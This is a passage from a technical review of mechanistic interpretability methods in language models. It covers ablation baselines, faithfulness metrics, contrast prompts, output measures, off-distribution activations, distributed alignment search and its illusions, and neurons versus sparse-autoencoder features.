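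The optimal constant can be very different from the mean. Suppose a head writes 2 on half the prompts and −2 on the rest, and later layers use only the square of this number. The square is always 4, so the model's output doesn't depend on which of the two values the head writes. But the mean is 0, so both zero ablation and mean ablation change the square to 0, and the head seems important. The optimal constant is 2 or −2, and ablating the head with either one has no effect.

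On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson measured the damage from replacing the output of each head and MLP block. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. By their definition, all the extra damage from the other replacements is spoofing, since the optimal constant removes just as much information about the prompt. Component rankings from the optimal constant also agreed best with those from matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero.

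This definition counts only the information a head carries about the prompt. The optimal constant for head A is 5, so the head's effect is zero, and the damage from removing the 5 counts as spoofing. That makes sense if we want to know which heads carry information, but the rest of the model still relies on the 5.

The choice of loss matters too. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark paper, describes a version that chooses the constant by minimising the loss on the task's text instead of the distance from the original model's predictions. A constant chosen this way could improve the model's performance on the task rather than preserve its original behaviour.

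Li and Janson then used each method to search for circuits. At 1,000 connections, the best circuit found with optimal constants departed from the full model 32% less than the best one found with matched prompts, and 88% less than the best one found with resampling. They also compared circuits found by search with the one Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the handmade one, whereas with the other replacements even smaller circuits had 84–85% less.

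Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal constants, because the handmade circuit came from a careful study and ought to score well. The argument is reasonable but partly circular, because the accuracy of the circuit used to judge the method is also in question. Tuning hundreds of constants on the task may also help a circuit reproduce the model's behaviour through a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

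They also repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's name with an optimal constant instead of adding noise to it. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last word then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% under noise. For groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant, down from 7.0% under noise. Using the constant therefore showed more clearly where attention brings in the answer.

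### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues found that their circuit kept 87% of the model's performance, but that figure depended on several choices of this kind. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found no two the same. They then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit under different combinations of choices, some of which gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

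Three changes made a consistent difference:

- Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised the score. When the test also respected the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%. This is awkward, because that version best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed.
- Resampled values gave lower scores than averages did, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
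- Ablating heads at every position, including the positions where the circuit says they matter, lowered the score.

The score also depends on the order of averaging and division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then expressed the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model has differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 4/4.1, or 98%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. On the real data, taking percentages first also gave much higher scores, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the full model barely preferred either name. The circuit matches the model well on average, but not on many individual prompts.

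Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit has no true score until researchers specify what replaces the removed activations. They show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew because its weights were compiled from a program. The network computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head uses each character's position, which it reads from the input. Zeroing that connection destroys the position information, so under this test the connection belongs in the circuit. But positions are the same for every input, so a value resampled from another input supplies the same position information, and the connection seems unnecessary.

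Earlier researchers graded three search algorithms that relied on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and none recovered it fully. All three recovered the correct circuit perfectly when they were graded against the resampling circuit instead and all searched over connections. For the two-name task, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the question includes how the model decides that a name should come next, and mean ablation if it is only about which name.

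### Changing the contrast prompt

Small changes to the wording of a matched source prompt affect which components patching can find. The base prompt is again "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". If the source prompt swaps the two names throughout, the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John" but is still the first name in the sentence, so patching can find components that track which name is the answer, but not those that track only its position. If "Mary" replaces only the second "John", both the answer and its position change. If a third person gives the drink, no name is repeated, and patching finds components that depend on the repetition.

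In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested how much these choices affect the results. They restored one head at a time in a corrupted run of GPT-2 small and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the second "John", they detected at most one of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer. When they corrupted the first mention of each name instead, nearly every version of the experiment detected all three.

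They also corrupted the same word in two ways, by adding noise to its embedding and by swapping in another name. Adding noise identified one of the two heads that detect a duplicated name, while swapping identified neither. With probability as the measure, swapping identified three of the four heads in layers 7 and 8, and adding noise identified two.

The difference between corrupting a prompt with noise and swapping in another prompt was larger for facts. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL and restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time at the end of the subject's name. With noise, they found the peak around layer 16 that Meng and colleagues had reported. When the corrupted prompt instead named a different subject, such as the Colosseum rather than the Eiffel Tower, the peak nearly vanished. The peak was two to five times higher with noise across the different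 numbers of blocks they restored together. On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, however, the swap gave the more concentrated result.

Changing the task can also change which components matter, though some matter in both tasks. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied how Qwen3-4B chooses between sooner and later rewards, and also gave it 160 pairs of prompts that asked it to classify a time horizon as short or long. In the classification task, the layer 24 attention block was still important, but the leading MLP blocks were mostly in layers 8 to 11 instead of layers 31 and 35. The attention block's role therefore seems more general than preference, while the late MLP blocks may be more specific to preference.

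### Choosing the output measure

The same patch can also look important or irrelevant, depending on how researchers score the output. Suppose a model's only possible next words are "Mary", "John" and "them", with logits of 4, 1 and 2. One patch lowers the logits of both names by 2, and another lowers only the logit of "John" by 2.

| Measure | Before | Both names lose 2 | "John" loses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
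| Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "them" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 84% | 49% | 88% |
| KL divergence from the original prediction (nats) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

The first patch has no effect on the usual logit difference, while the second has a large effect. The first patch has a much larger effect than the second when measured by probability or KL divergence. The first two rows differ only in the rival token. Using "John" as the rival tests how the model chooses between the names, while using "them" tests why it outputs a name at all.

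Probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found that it missed one of two such heads, 11.10. In their corrupted run, the right answer, "Mary", had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring an opposing head could lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, but a head had to lower it by more than 0.027 to count as detected. Logit difference and KL divergence both detected 11.10. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and probability missed both opposing heads.

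The measure also affected where the model seemed to recall facts. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name and compared this total with the total for the tokens in the middle of the name. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle ones if they measured probability, but only 0.77 times if they measured the logit difference. The claim that the model recalls facts mainly at the last token of the name therefore depends partly on measuring probability.

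Other measures can hide gradual changes. Heimersheim and Nanda show this by patching successive layers of GPT-2 medium as it completes a sentence about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rank of the right answer changed only around layer 15, where the answer overtook the last tokens ranked above it. Its log-probability levelled off after layer 17, because it can't rise much once the answer is already by far the most likely token. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures, which takes little compute, and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree. They also advise checking each token's logit separately, which in the second patch above would show that the logit for "Mary" had not risen.

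KL divergence is useful when the aim is to reproduce everything the model does, because it counts a change in either direction as an error. For the same reason, it also picks up changes unrelated to the question being studied.

### Activations that no prompt would produce

All these experiments depend on the network processing the replaced activation in its usual way, which it may not do if the intervention puts it into a state that it would never reach by itself.

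Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. On ordinary prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When another name replaced the second "John", they attended to the new right answer in much the same way. With noise on that word, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring what the heads in layers 7 and 8 had copied recovered all of the logit difference after a swap, but only 49% of it after noise. Noise also made 0.10, a duplicate-detecting head that normally helps, look harmful.

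Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words, which keeps both prompts natural. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the patched run still mixes activations from two prompts. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show why with a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius *r*, centred on zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate of (r, 0) and the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is √2 × r from the centre.

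The only convex shapes that avoid this are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, where each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others' values. Activations in a trained network are usually correlated, so patching enough pairs of prompts will produce some unnatural combinations. The same applies to patching a single head, since its new output may never occur alongside the other heads' old outputs.

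Grant and colleagues checked three common interventions on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They added the average difference between two groups of activations, replaced activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them, and swapped learned directions between prompts. They then measured how far the altered activations, as a group, would have to move to match natural ones. In all three cases, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this alone doesn't make the earlier results wrong.

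The danger is that an unnatural activation can produce the expected output for the wrong reason. One of their examples is a layer that computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On every natural input, *h*₁ equals *h*₂, so they cancel and only *h*₃ and *h*₄ affect the output. A base activation of (1, 1, 1, 1) gives a *y* of 1, and a source activation of (3, 3, −1, −1) gives a *y* of −1. Patching only *h*₂ produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and changes *y* to −1, exactly the source run's output. *h*₂ therefore seems to carry the whole answer, although it normally has no net effect. Grant and colleagues think such perfect cancellation is unlikely in practice, but the first-layer head in Janiak and colleagues' four-layer model comes fairly close, since later heads erased its output.

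In another example, one hidden unit stays off on every natural input, while two others detect inputs of class A and are off for class B. Adding the average difference between the classes' activations to one class B activation switches on the first unit, which produces the same score as a real class A input. A researcher would conclude that the added direction carries the model's concept of class A, but the decision went through a pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs.

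The altered state can also have effects that don't show up at first. In an extended version of this network, the patched activation gives the expected answer in most contexts. But a signal of 0.75 from elsewhere in the network now produces a third answer, which would normally require a signal of at least 1. Only a test in the right context would reveal this, and researchers can't test every context.

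### When an unnatural activation is harmless

Some departures from the natural range make no difference. If the next layer multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix *W*, and *v* is a direction for which *Wv* = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh

The layer's result is the same however large *v* is. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 7 has no effect, even if 7 never occurs with the activation's other values. Grant and colleagues add that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. A departure that doesn't change the final output may still invalidate a claim about the intermediate steps.

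The most obvious remedy is to move each patched activation to the nearest point in the natural range before running the later layers. In the hidden-unit example, Grant and colleagues move it into the region spanned by class A activations. The third unit switches off and the network no longer outputs class A. They take this as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the effect. But the new point is the exact average of the two kinds of class A activation, and the network still doesn't classify it as class A. An average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, which is also a problem for mean ablation.

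Grant and colleagues propose a change to methods that learn which directions to swap. During training, they penalise the distance between each patched activation and the average of real activations that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing the method's accuracy. In a small artificial network, training on the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on new classes. Smaller departures from natural activations predicted better transfer, with the size of the departure explaining 73% of the variance. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

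*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, offers a simpler check. It records each component's natural activations and computes how far a patched activation lies from their mean, adjusted for how much they vary (the Mahalanobis distance). By default, it flags distances above 2 and labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two answers' scores.

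Both thresholds are doubtful. On average, the squared distance of a Gaussian activation from the mean equals the number of dimensions, so a typical 64-dimensional activation has a distance of about 8. Unless the software rescales distances, the distance threshold would flag nearly every activation. Patching a component that really matters should also produce a large effect, so effect size can't show whether the pathway was natural.

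A better control is to make equally unnatural changes somewhere else. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this in Google's Gemma 3, in a study of how models state confidence in their answers. The researchers steered, patched and added noise to activations at one token position and at the next. Each intervention moved the activations about equally far from their original values at both positions, but the effects on stated confidence were very different, and the main effect was specific to the first position. General disruption is therefore a poor explanation of the result. The control is weaker evidence against a hidden pathway, because whether a change activates one depends on its direction as well as its size.

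## Experiments that change the units: components, neurons and learned directions

After choosing a reference value, a contrast prompt and an output measure, a researcher still has to choose whole components, single neurons or learned directions as the units. This choice can change both the explanation and how far it applies beyond the examples that produced it.

### Whole components and single neurons

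*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares components with neurons on six tasks: the two-name task, two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC science questions. The five models come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and have at most 4 billion parameters. Each has between 234 and 1,188 components, but at least 229,000 MLP neurons.

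For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers scored every unit with EAP-IG and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the units kept on at least half of the examples. The researchers then repeated the procedure with RelP.

They wanted a circuit to be consistent, meaning that most of the units important on any one example belong to it. It also had to be specific, meaning that zeroing it harms its own task more than zeroing the other five tasks' circuits does. A third measure, necessity, compares the damage from zeroing the circuit with the damage from zeroing a random set of the same size. The first row of the table gives medians over models and tasks, and the other rows give averages.

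| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's top units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy lost beyond a random set, as a share of original accuracy | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Accuracy lost beyond other tasks' circuits (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| The same, replacing units with averages instead of zero | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

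With EAP-IG, the same components recurred across examples and removing them did a lot of damage, but removing another task's circuit did almost exactly as much. A component circuit for addition is therefore weak evidence about how the model adds. The neuron circuits, by contrast, mattered far more for their own task than for the others, but they covered only about 4% of the neurons that scored highly on a typical example.

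Part of the first result is unavoidable in Gemma 2 2B. The model has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so a 10% circuit has 24 components, and EAP-IG selected MLP blocks for nearly all of them. Any two sets of 24 blocks drawn from the same 26 share at least 22, whatever the tasks. It is also unclear how the researchers could draw a properly matched random set with so few MLP blocks left over. But the finding doesn't depend on Gemma, because circuits in the Llama and Qwen models had room for many heads and their specificity was also close to zero.

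In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads appeared in all six circuits. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text, and the other two attended to whichever words the task made relevant. Zeroing only the components that belonged to the addition circuit and not to another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, the same kind of intervention reduced accuracy elsewhere about as much as on the task itself, or more.

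In 2024 Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for the two-name task were also used in a task about coloured objects, and they took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. Overlap alone can't establish that, since circuits for addition and science questions overlap too. But this doesn't refute their claim, because they counted heads, while most of the components common to all the tasks in Llama were MLP blocks.

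### When the method matters more than the task

EAP-IG and RelP often found different circuits for the same task. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one. When the units were components, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. If each circuit had 70 components, the first figure would mean about 26 in common and the second about 50.

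Changing the attribution method therefore alters the component circuit more than changing the task does. Part of the disagreement probably comes from RelP's different rules for the backward pass. In this experiment, RelP also took its gradient in the corrupted run alone. For neurons, changing the task made the larger difference. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an index of 0.16, but circuits for different tasks barely overlapped unless both were ARC tasks.

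All the main findings held when activations were replaced with averages rather than zeros. The accuracy losses from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for components, and at 0.86 (EAP-IG) and 0.80 (RelP) for neurons. This rules out the use of zero as the cause of the pattern. But both ablations were tested on the same circuits, so the comparison doesn't show how the search for a circuit depends on its reference value.

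### Distributed alignment search

The architecture defines components and neurons, but the unit can also be learned. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a direction that carries a particular variable.

The researcher begins with a hypothesis about the steps of the computation. For a network that adds *i*, *j* and *k*, the hypothesis might be that it first computes *S* = *i* + *j* and then adds *k*. Suppose the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. If the researcher could replace only *S* in the base run with its value from the source run, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Without any replacement, the base run outputs 6 and the source run outputs 15.

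DAS tries to produce that 12 by changing the base activation along a single direction *d* of length 1:

h_patched = h_base + d × [d · (h_source − h_base)]

The part of the activation along *d* comes from the source run, and the part perpendicular to *d* is unchanged. Training adjusts *d* over many pairs of inputs while the network's weights stay fixed. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the answer that the hypothesis predicts. If one direction isn't enough, DAS can learn several perpendicular directions and swap the parts of the activation along all of them at once.

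The standard score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of test pairs on which the patched network gives the predicted answer. If the network outputs the predicted sum on 80 of 100 pairs, its IIA is 0.8.

Unlike single-neuron patching, DAS can find a variable that is spread across many neurons. But it searches a huge space of directions for one that produces the desired answer, so it may find one that the network doesn't normally use to produce that answer. DAS allows only linear directions, since a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map could make almost any hypothesis fit, but this restriction turned out not to be enough to prevent the problem.

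### The dormant pathway

In 2023 Makelov and colleagues described an illusion that can arise even with one direction. In their toy network, the input *x* becomes an activation of three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant because it is always zero, though it would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries *x* to the output.

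Take a base run with *x* = 1 and a source run with *x* = −1. Now swap the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally:

1. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1.
2. The source activation is (−1, 0, −1), so the difference between them is (−2, 0, −2).
3. The part of this difference along the chosen direction is (−1, −1, 0).
4. Adding it to the base activation gives (0, −1, 1), and the output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1.

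The swap reproduces the source run's output exactly, so the direction would have a perfect IIA even though it excludes the one number the network uses. The difference in the disconnected number pushed the dormant one away from zero. If we had copied both numbers in full, the activation would have been (−1, 0, 1) and the output would have stayed at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in a language model on the two-name task. Swapping one direction in an MLP's activations reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while swapping all of that MLP's activations increased it by 8%.

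Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024. They argued that such effects can be meaningful, and that well-supported cases would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The disagreement is partly about whether an attribution should explain what produced an answer or what the network could be made to do. The second number had no part in producing the toy network's answer, but the pathway through it is real, and someone steering the model might use it. A pathway could also be dormant on the prompts a researcher tested but active on others. To show this, the researcher would have to find inputs that activate it, because a successful swap doesn't show that any exist.

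### Why a part can exceed the whole

Copying only the part of an activation that lies along a learned direction often moves the output further than copying the entire activation. In 2024, Tigges and others reported a sentiment direction that scored 109.8% on a scale where copying the whole state at every position scores 100%. For these scores to measure what the network computes, part of an activation would have to contribute more than the whole.

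Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this happens. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the source run differs from the base run by (1, 1). The gradient of the output with respect to the activation is (3, −1), so raising the first number by 1 raises the output by 3, and raising the second by 1 lowers it by 1. To a first approximation, swapping along a direction *d* has the effect

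effect(d) = (gradient · d) × (d · difference)

The table applies this to several swaps.

| What the researcher swaps | Change in the activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 1) | 2 |
| The first number | (1, 0) | 3 |
| The second number | (0, 1) | −1 |
| The best single direction | (1.17, 0.28) | 3.24 |
| The direction at right angles to it | (−0.17, 0.72) | −1.24 |

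The effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as 3 and −1 do, and 3.24 and −1.24. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. The largest effect that any single direction can have is

½ × (gradient · difference + length of gradient × length of difference) = ½ × (2 + √10 × √2) ≈ 3.24

The best direction lies halfway between the gradient and the difference. It raises the first number by 1.17, more than the source run's increase of 1, so its advantage doesn't come from carrying the variable more cleanly.

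An effect of 3 doesn't mean that the first number is a bad explanation either. The first number may carry the variable while the second carries something that opposes it. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether this is the case.

### Changing only the training objective

The network determines the range of possible effects, here from −1.24 to 3.24, and the training objective determines where in that range a learned direction ends up. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so it favours the top of the range. A squared error with a target of 2 would favour a direction with an effect of 2, such as the difference between the two runs or the gradient.

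Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state before the output, because copying that whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. Some direction could reliably exceed this effect in 1,124 combinations of model and task. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of them, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3, depending on the model. Training from the same starting directions with a squared-error loss, whose target was the effect of replacing the prompt, produced effects that differed from that target by a median of 3%.

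For tasks with two possible answers, they could even predict the size of the problem before training. If θ is the angle between the average difference and the direction that the output reads, then

largest effect ÷ whole effect = ½ × (1 + 1 / cos θ)

In the two-number example, cos θ is 0.447 and the ratio is 1.62. In real models, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. Most of the difference between two runs was therefore at right angles to the direction that affects the output, so changing one direction could have a much larger effect than changing the whole activation.

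Some number-agreement tasks changed the noun along with its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, the excess was about the same. This makes it less likely that a second feature was cancelling the variable's effect and causing whole-state patching to understate it.

Inside the network, copying the whole state at one position changes the output less than replacing the prompt does, and the size of that change has to be measured. In experiments on six models with up to about a billion parameters, DAS with cross-entropy reliably had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS had an effect but whole-state patching had no reliable positive effect. These DAS effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the prompt.

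A squared error no longer solved the problem when its target was the effect of replacing the prompt, because a single location may produce only a fraction of that effect. When the target was instead the effect of replacing the whole state at that location, the result ended up close to the target.

Much of the excess inside the network came from attention. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a film review containing "I cherished it". Copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 had about 0.1 times the effect of replacing the prompt, while copying the DAS direction had 0.86 times the effect. Holding attention weights at their base-run values reduced the DAS effect to 0.09. The learned direction had made later heads attend more to that word, whereas actually changing the review hardly did. Across all locations, freezing attention removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the total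 whole-state effect.

### What this does to published scores

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark, ranks methods for finding directions by how much swapping activations along those directions changes the model's output. DAS came first, with a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and found that nearly all of this lead came from effects beyond those produced by copying the whole state at the same locations. CausalGym also reports scores after subtracting each method's score on arbitrary labels, and on that measure DAS beat whole-state patching only in the two smallest models.

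A rerun of the sentiment direction experiment on the same model gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. Because the interval includes values below 100%, the true effect behind the original 109.8% may not exceed 100%.

The excess doesn't always show up in IIA, because IIA counts a swap that barely produces the right answer the same as one that far overshoots. If DAS and whole-state patching both get every pair right, their accuracies are equal even if their effects are very different. When whole-state patching gets some pairs wrong, the excess can show up as higher accuracy for DAS. At 8,800 locations inside the network, for example, DAS had a median accuracy of 0.33 and whole-state patching had 0.16.

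### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction should compare it with whole-state patching at the same location:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state. Do this for the location alone and also together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, in case the location matters only in combination. Use the larger contribution as the reference.
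2. Divide the learned effect by the reference. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
3. If the reference isn't reliably above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the swap with attention frozen. In the film review, the ratio was 0.97 for "sweet" at layer 8 and 8.5 for "cherished" at layer 10. The check needs at most five patched runs per pair of prompts, so there is little reason to skip it.

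It measures only the size of an effect, though, and the wrong direction can have an effect of the right size. In the toy network with the dormant number, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so its ratio is 1 and it passes. The direction fails only if the researcher treats the first two numbers as the location, because copying those in full has no effect.

The check can also raise doubts about a direction that is mostly right. On the two-name task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole vector. They had other evidence that this direction was largely faithful to the model's computation. When a direction has a larger effect than the whole vector, we should therefore lose more confidence in the size of the effect than in the direction.

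### The case for learned features

Unlike DAS, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a hypothesis about a variable before it can look for directions. It is a separate network trained to rebuild activations as weighted sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Anthropic (2025) described its approach to interpretability as identifying features, then working out the circuits through which they interact.

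Researchers turned to learned features because neurons looked unpromising. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three reasons: single neurons fire on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts appear to be spread over many neurons. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

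Features can also be difficult to use as units of a circuit. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing a feature through an MLP block can therefore give a circuit too large to use. A dictionary must also be trained for each layer, and it reconstructs the activations only approximately.

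*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* directly compares SAE features with neurons on Gemma 2 2B, using about 16,000 features per layer. Zeroing a task's feature circuit removed 28.3% more of that task's accuracy than zeroing other tasks' circuits did. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.7%. Features recurred somewhat more often than neurons. On average, the task circuit covered 17.3% of an example's top features and 9.4% of its top neurons, but most of this difference came from addition, where the figures were 41% and 4%. Dictionaries four times as large did not improve consistency on the three tasks where they were tested.

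The feature circuits were also about a tenth of the size, with 226 features on average compared with 2,242 neurons. Much of this difference comes from the selection rule. The researchers took the top 10% of all 240,000 neurons, or about 24,000 per example. For features, they took the top 10% of only those that differed between the two prompts, or about 1,100 to 3,100. The small feature circuits did match the neuron circuits in necessity, which is in their favour. But the SAEs left between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, and the researchers kept this unexplained part intact whenever they zeroed a feature.

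Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features. If so, researchers can trace a circuit through the model's own neurons without first training an SAE.

### The case for neurons

The older objections mostly came from studying what makes a neuron fire, whereas Shone and Dunlap study what it writes to the residual stream. Each neuron has one fixed output vector, so it can only push the stream forwards or backwards along one line. Shone and Dunlap interpret this vector with the Jacobian lens, then test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

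One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They agree that each fact is spread across many neurons, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

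*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire (October 2026), makes a broader claim. It counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately, as "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

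Cammarata thinks that most of what looked like superposition is a neuron coming to detect related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation is plausible for that neuron, but it makes the 90% figure depend on how broadly one groups related patterns. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns that the figure also changes with how many weak activations one counts.

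Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) ran more tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP blocks (the experts) for each token. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

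That is a fairly easy test, since random text will rarely be about the neuron's topic. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's activations token by token. Putting the simulated values back into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. This worked where the neuron fired strongly. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

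inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, asking how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a complete explanation of a single prediction would get longer as models grew. These figures also depend on the reference frame. They use zero as the replacement value and average loss as the measure, and a small rise in average loss could hide a large change in some particular behaviour.

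In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons, which need no training, steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Most neurons can have one clear job even though neuron circuits hardly recur from one example of a task to the next, if those jobs are narrow. A neuron that writes "John" should matter when the answer is "John" and not when it is "Mary". The SAE experiment on Gemma is consistent with this. Zeroing the 256 features that recurred across two-name sentences left the model's accuracy at 100%, while zeroing each sentence's own top features reduced the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. The researchers concluded that the recurring features encode the sentence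 template, while the features that select the name change from sentence to sentence. If so, a list of recurring neurons or features will leave out much of how the model chooses a name. A better description would have to group units that do the same job for different names.

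## Studies that run observational and causal tests on the same model

Researchers can check how well observational evidence predicts causal effects by running both kinds of test on the same activations. For example, if a probe can read a property from a layer, they can remove the information the probe used and see whether the model's predictions change. Agreement between the two tests ranges from close to almost none across studies, and it depends a lot on what the researchers recorded and what they removed.

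### Erasing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a test of this kind for BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. They started with a linear probe for a grammatical property such as part of speech. A probe that uses a single direction *w*, scaled to length 1, responds only to the part of the activation *h* that lies along *w*. Subtracting that part leaves the probe with nothing to go on:

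h′ = h − (w · h) w

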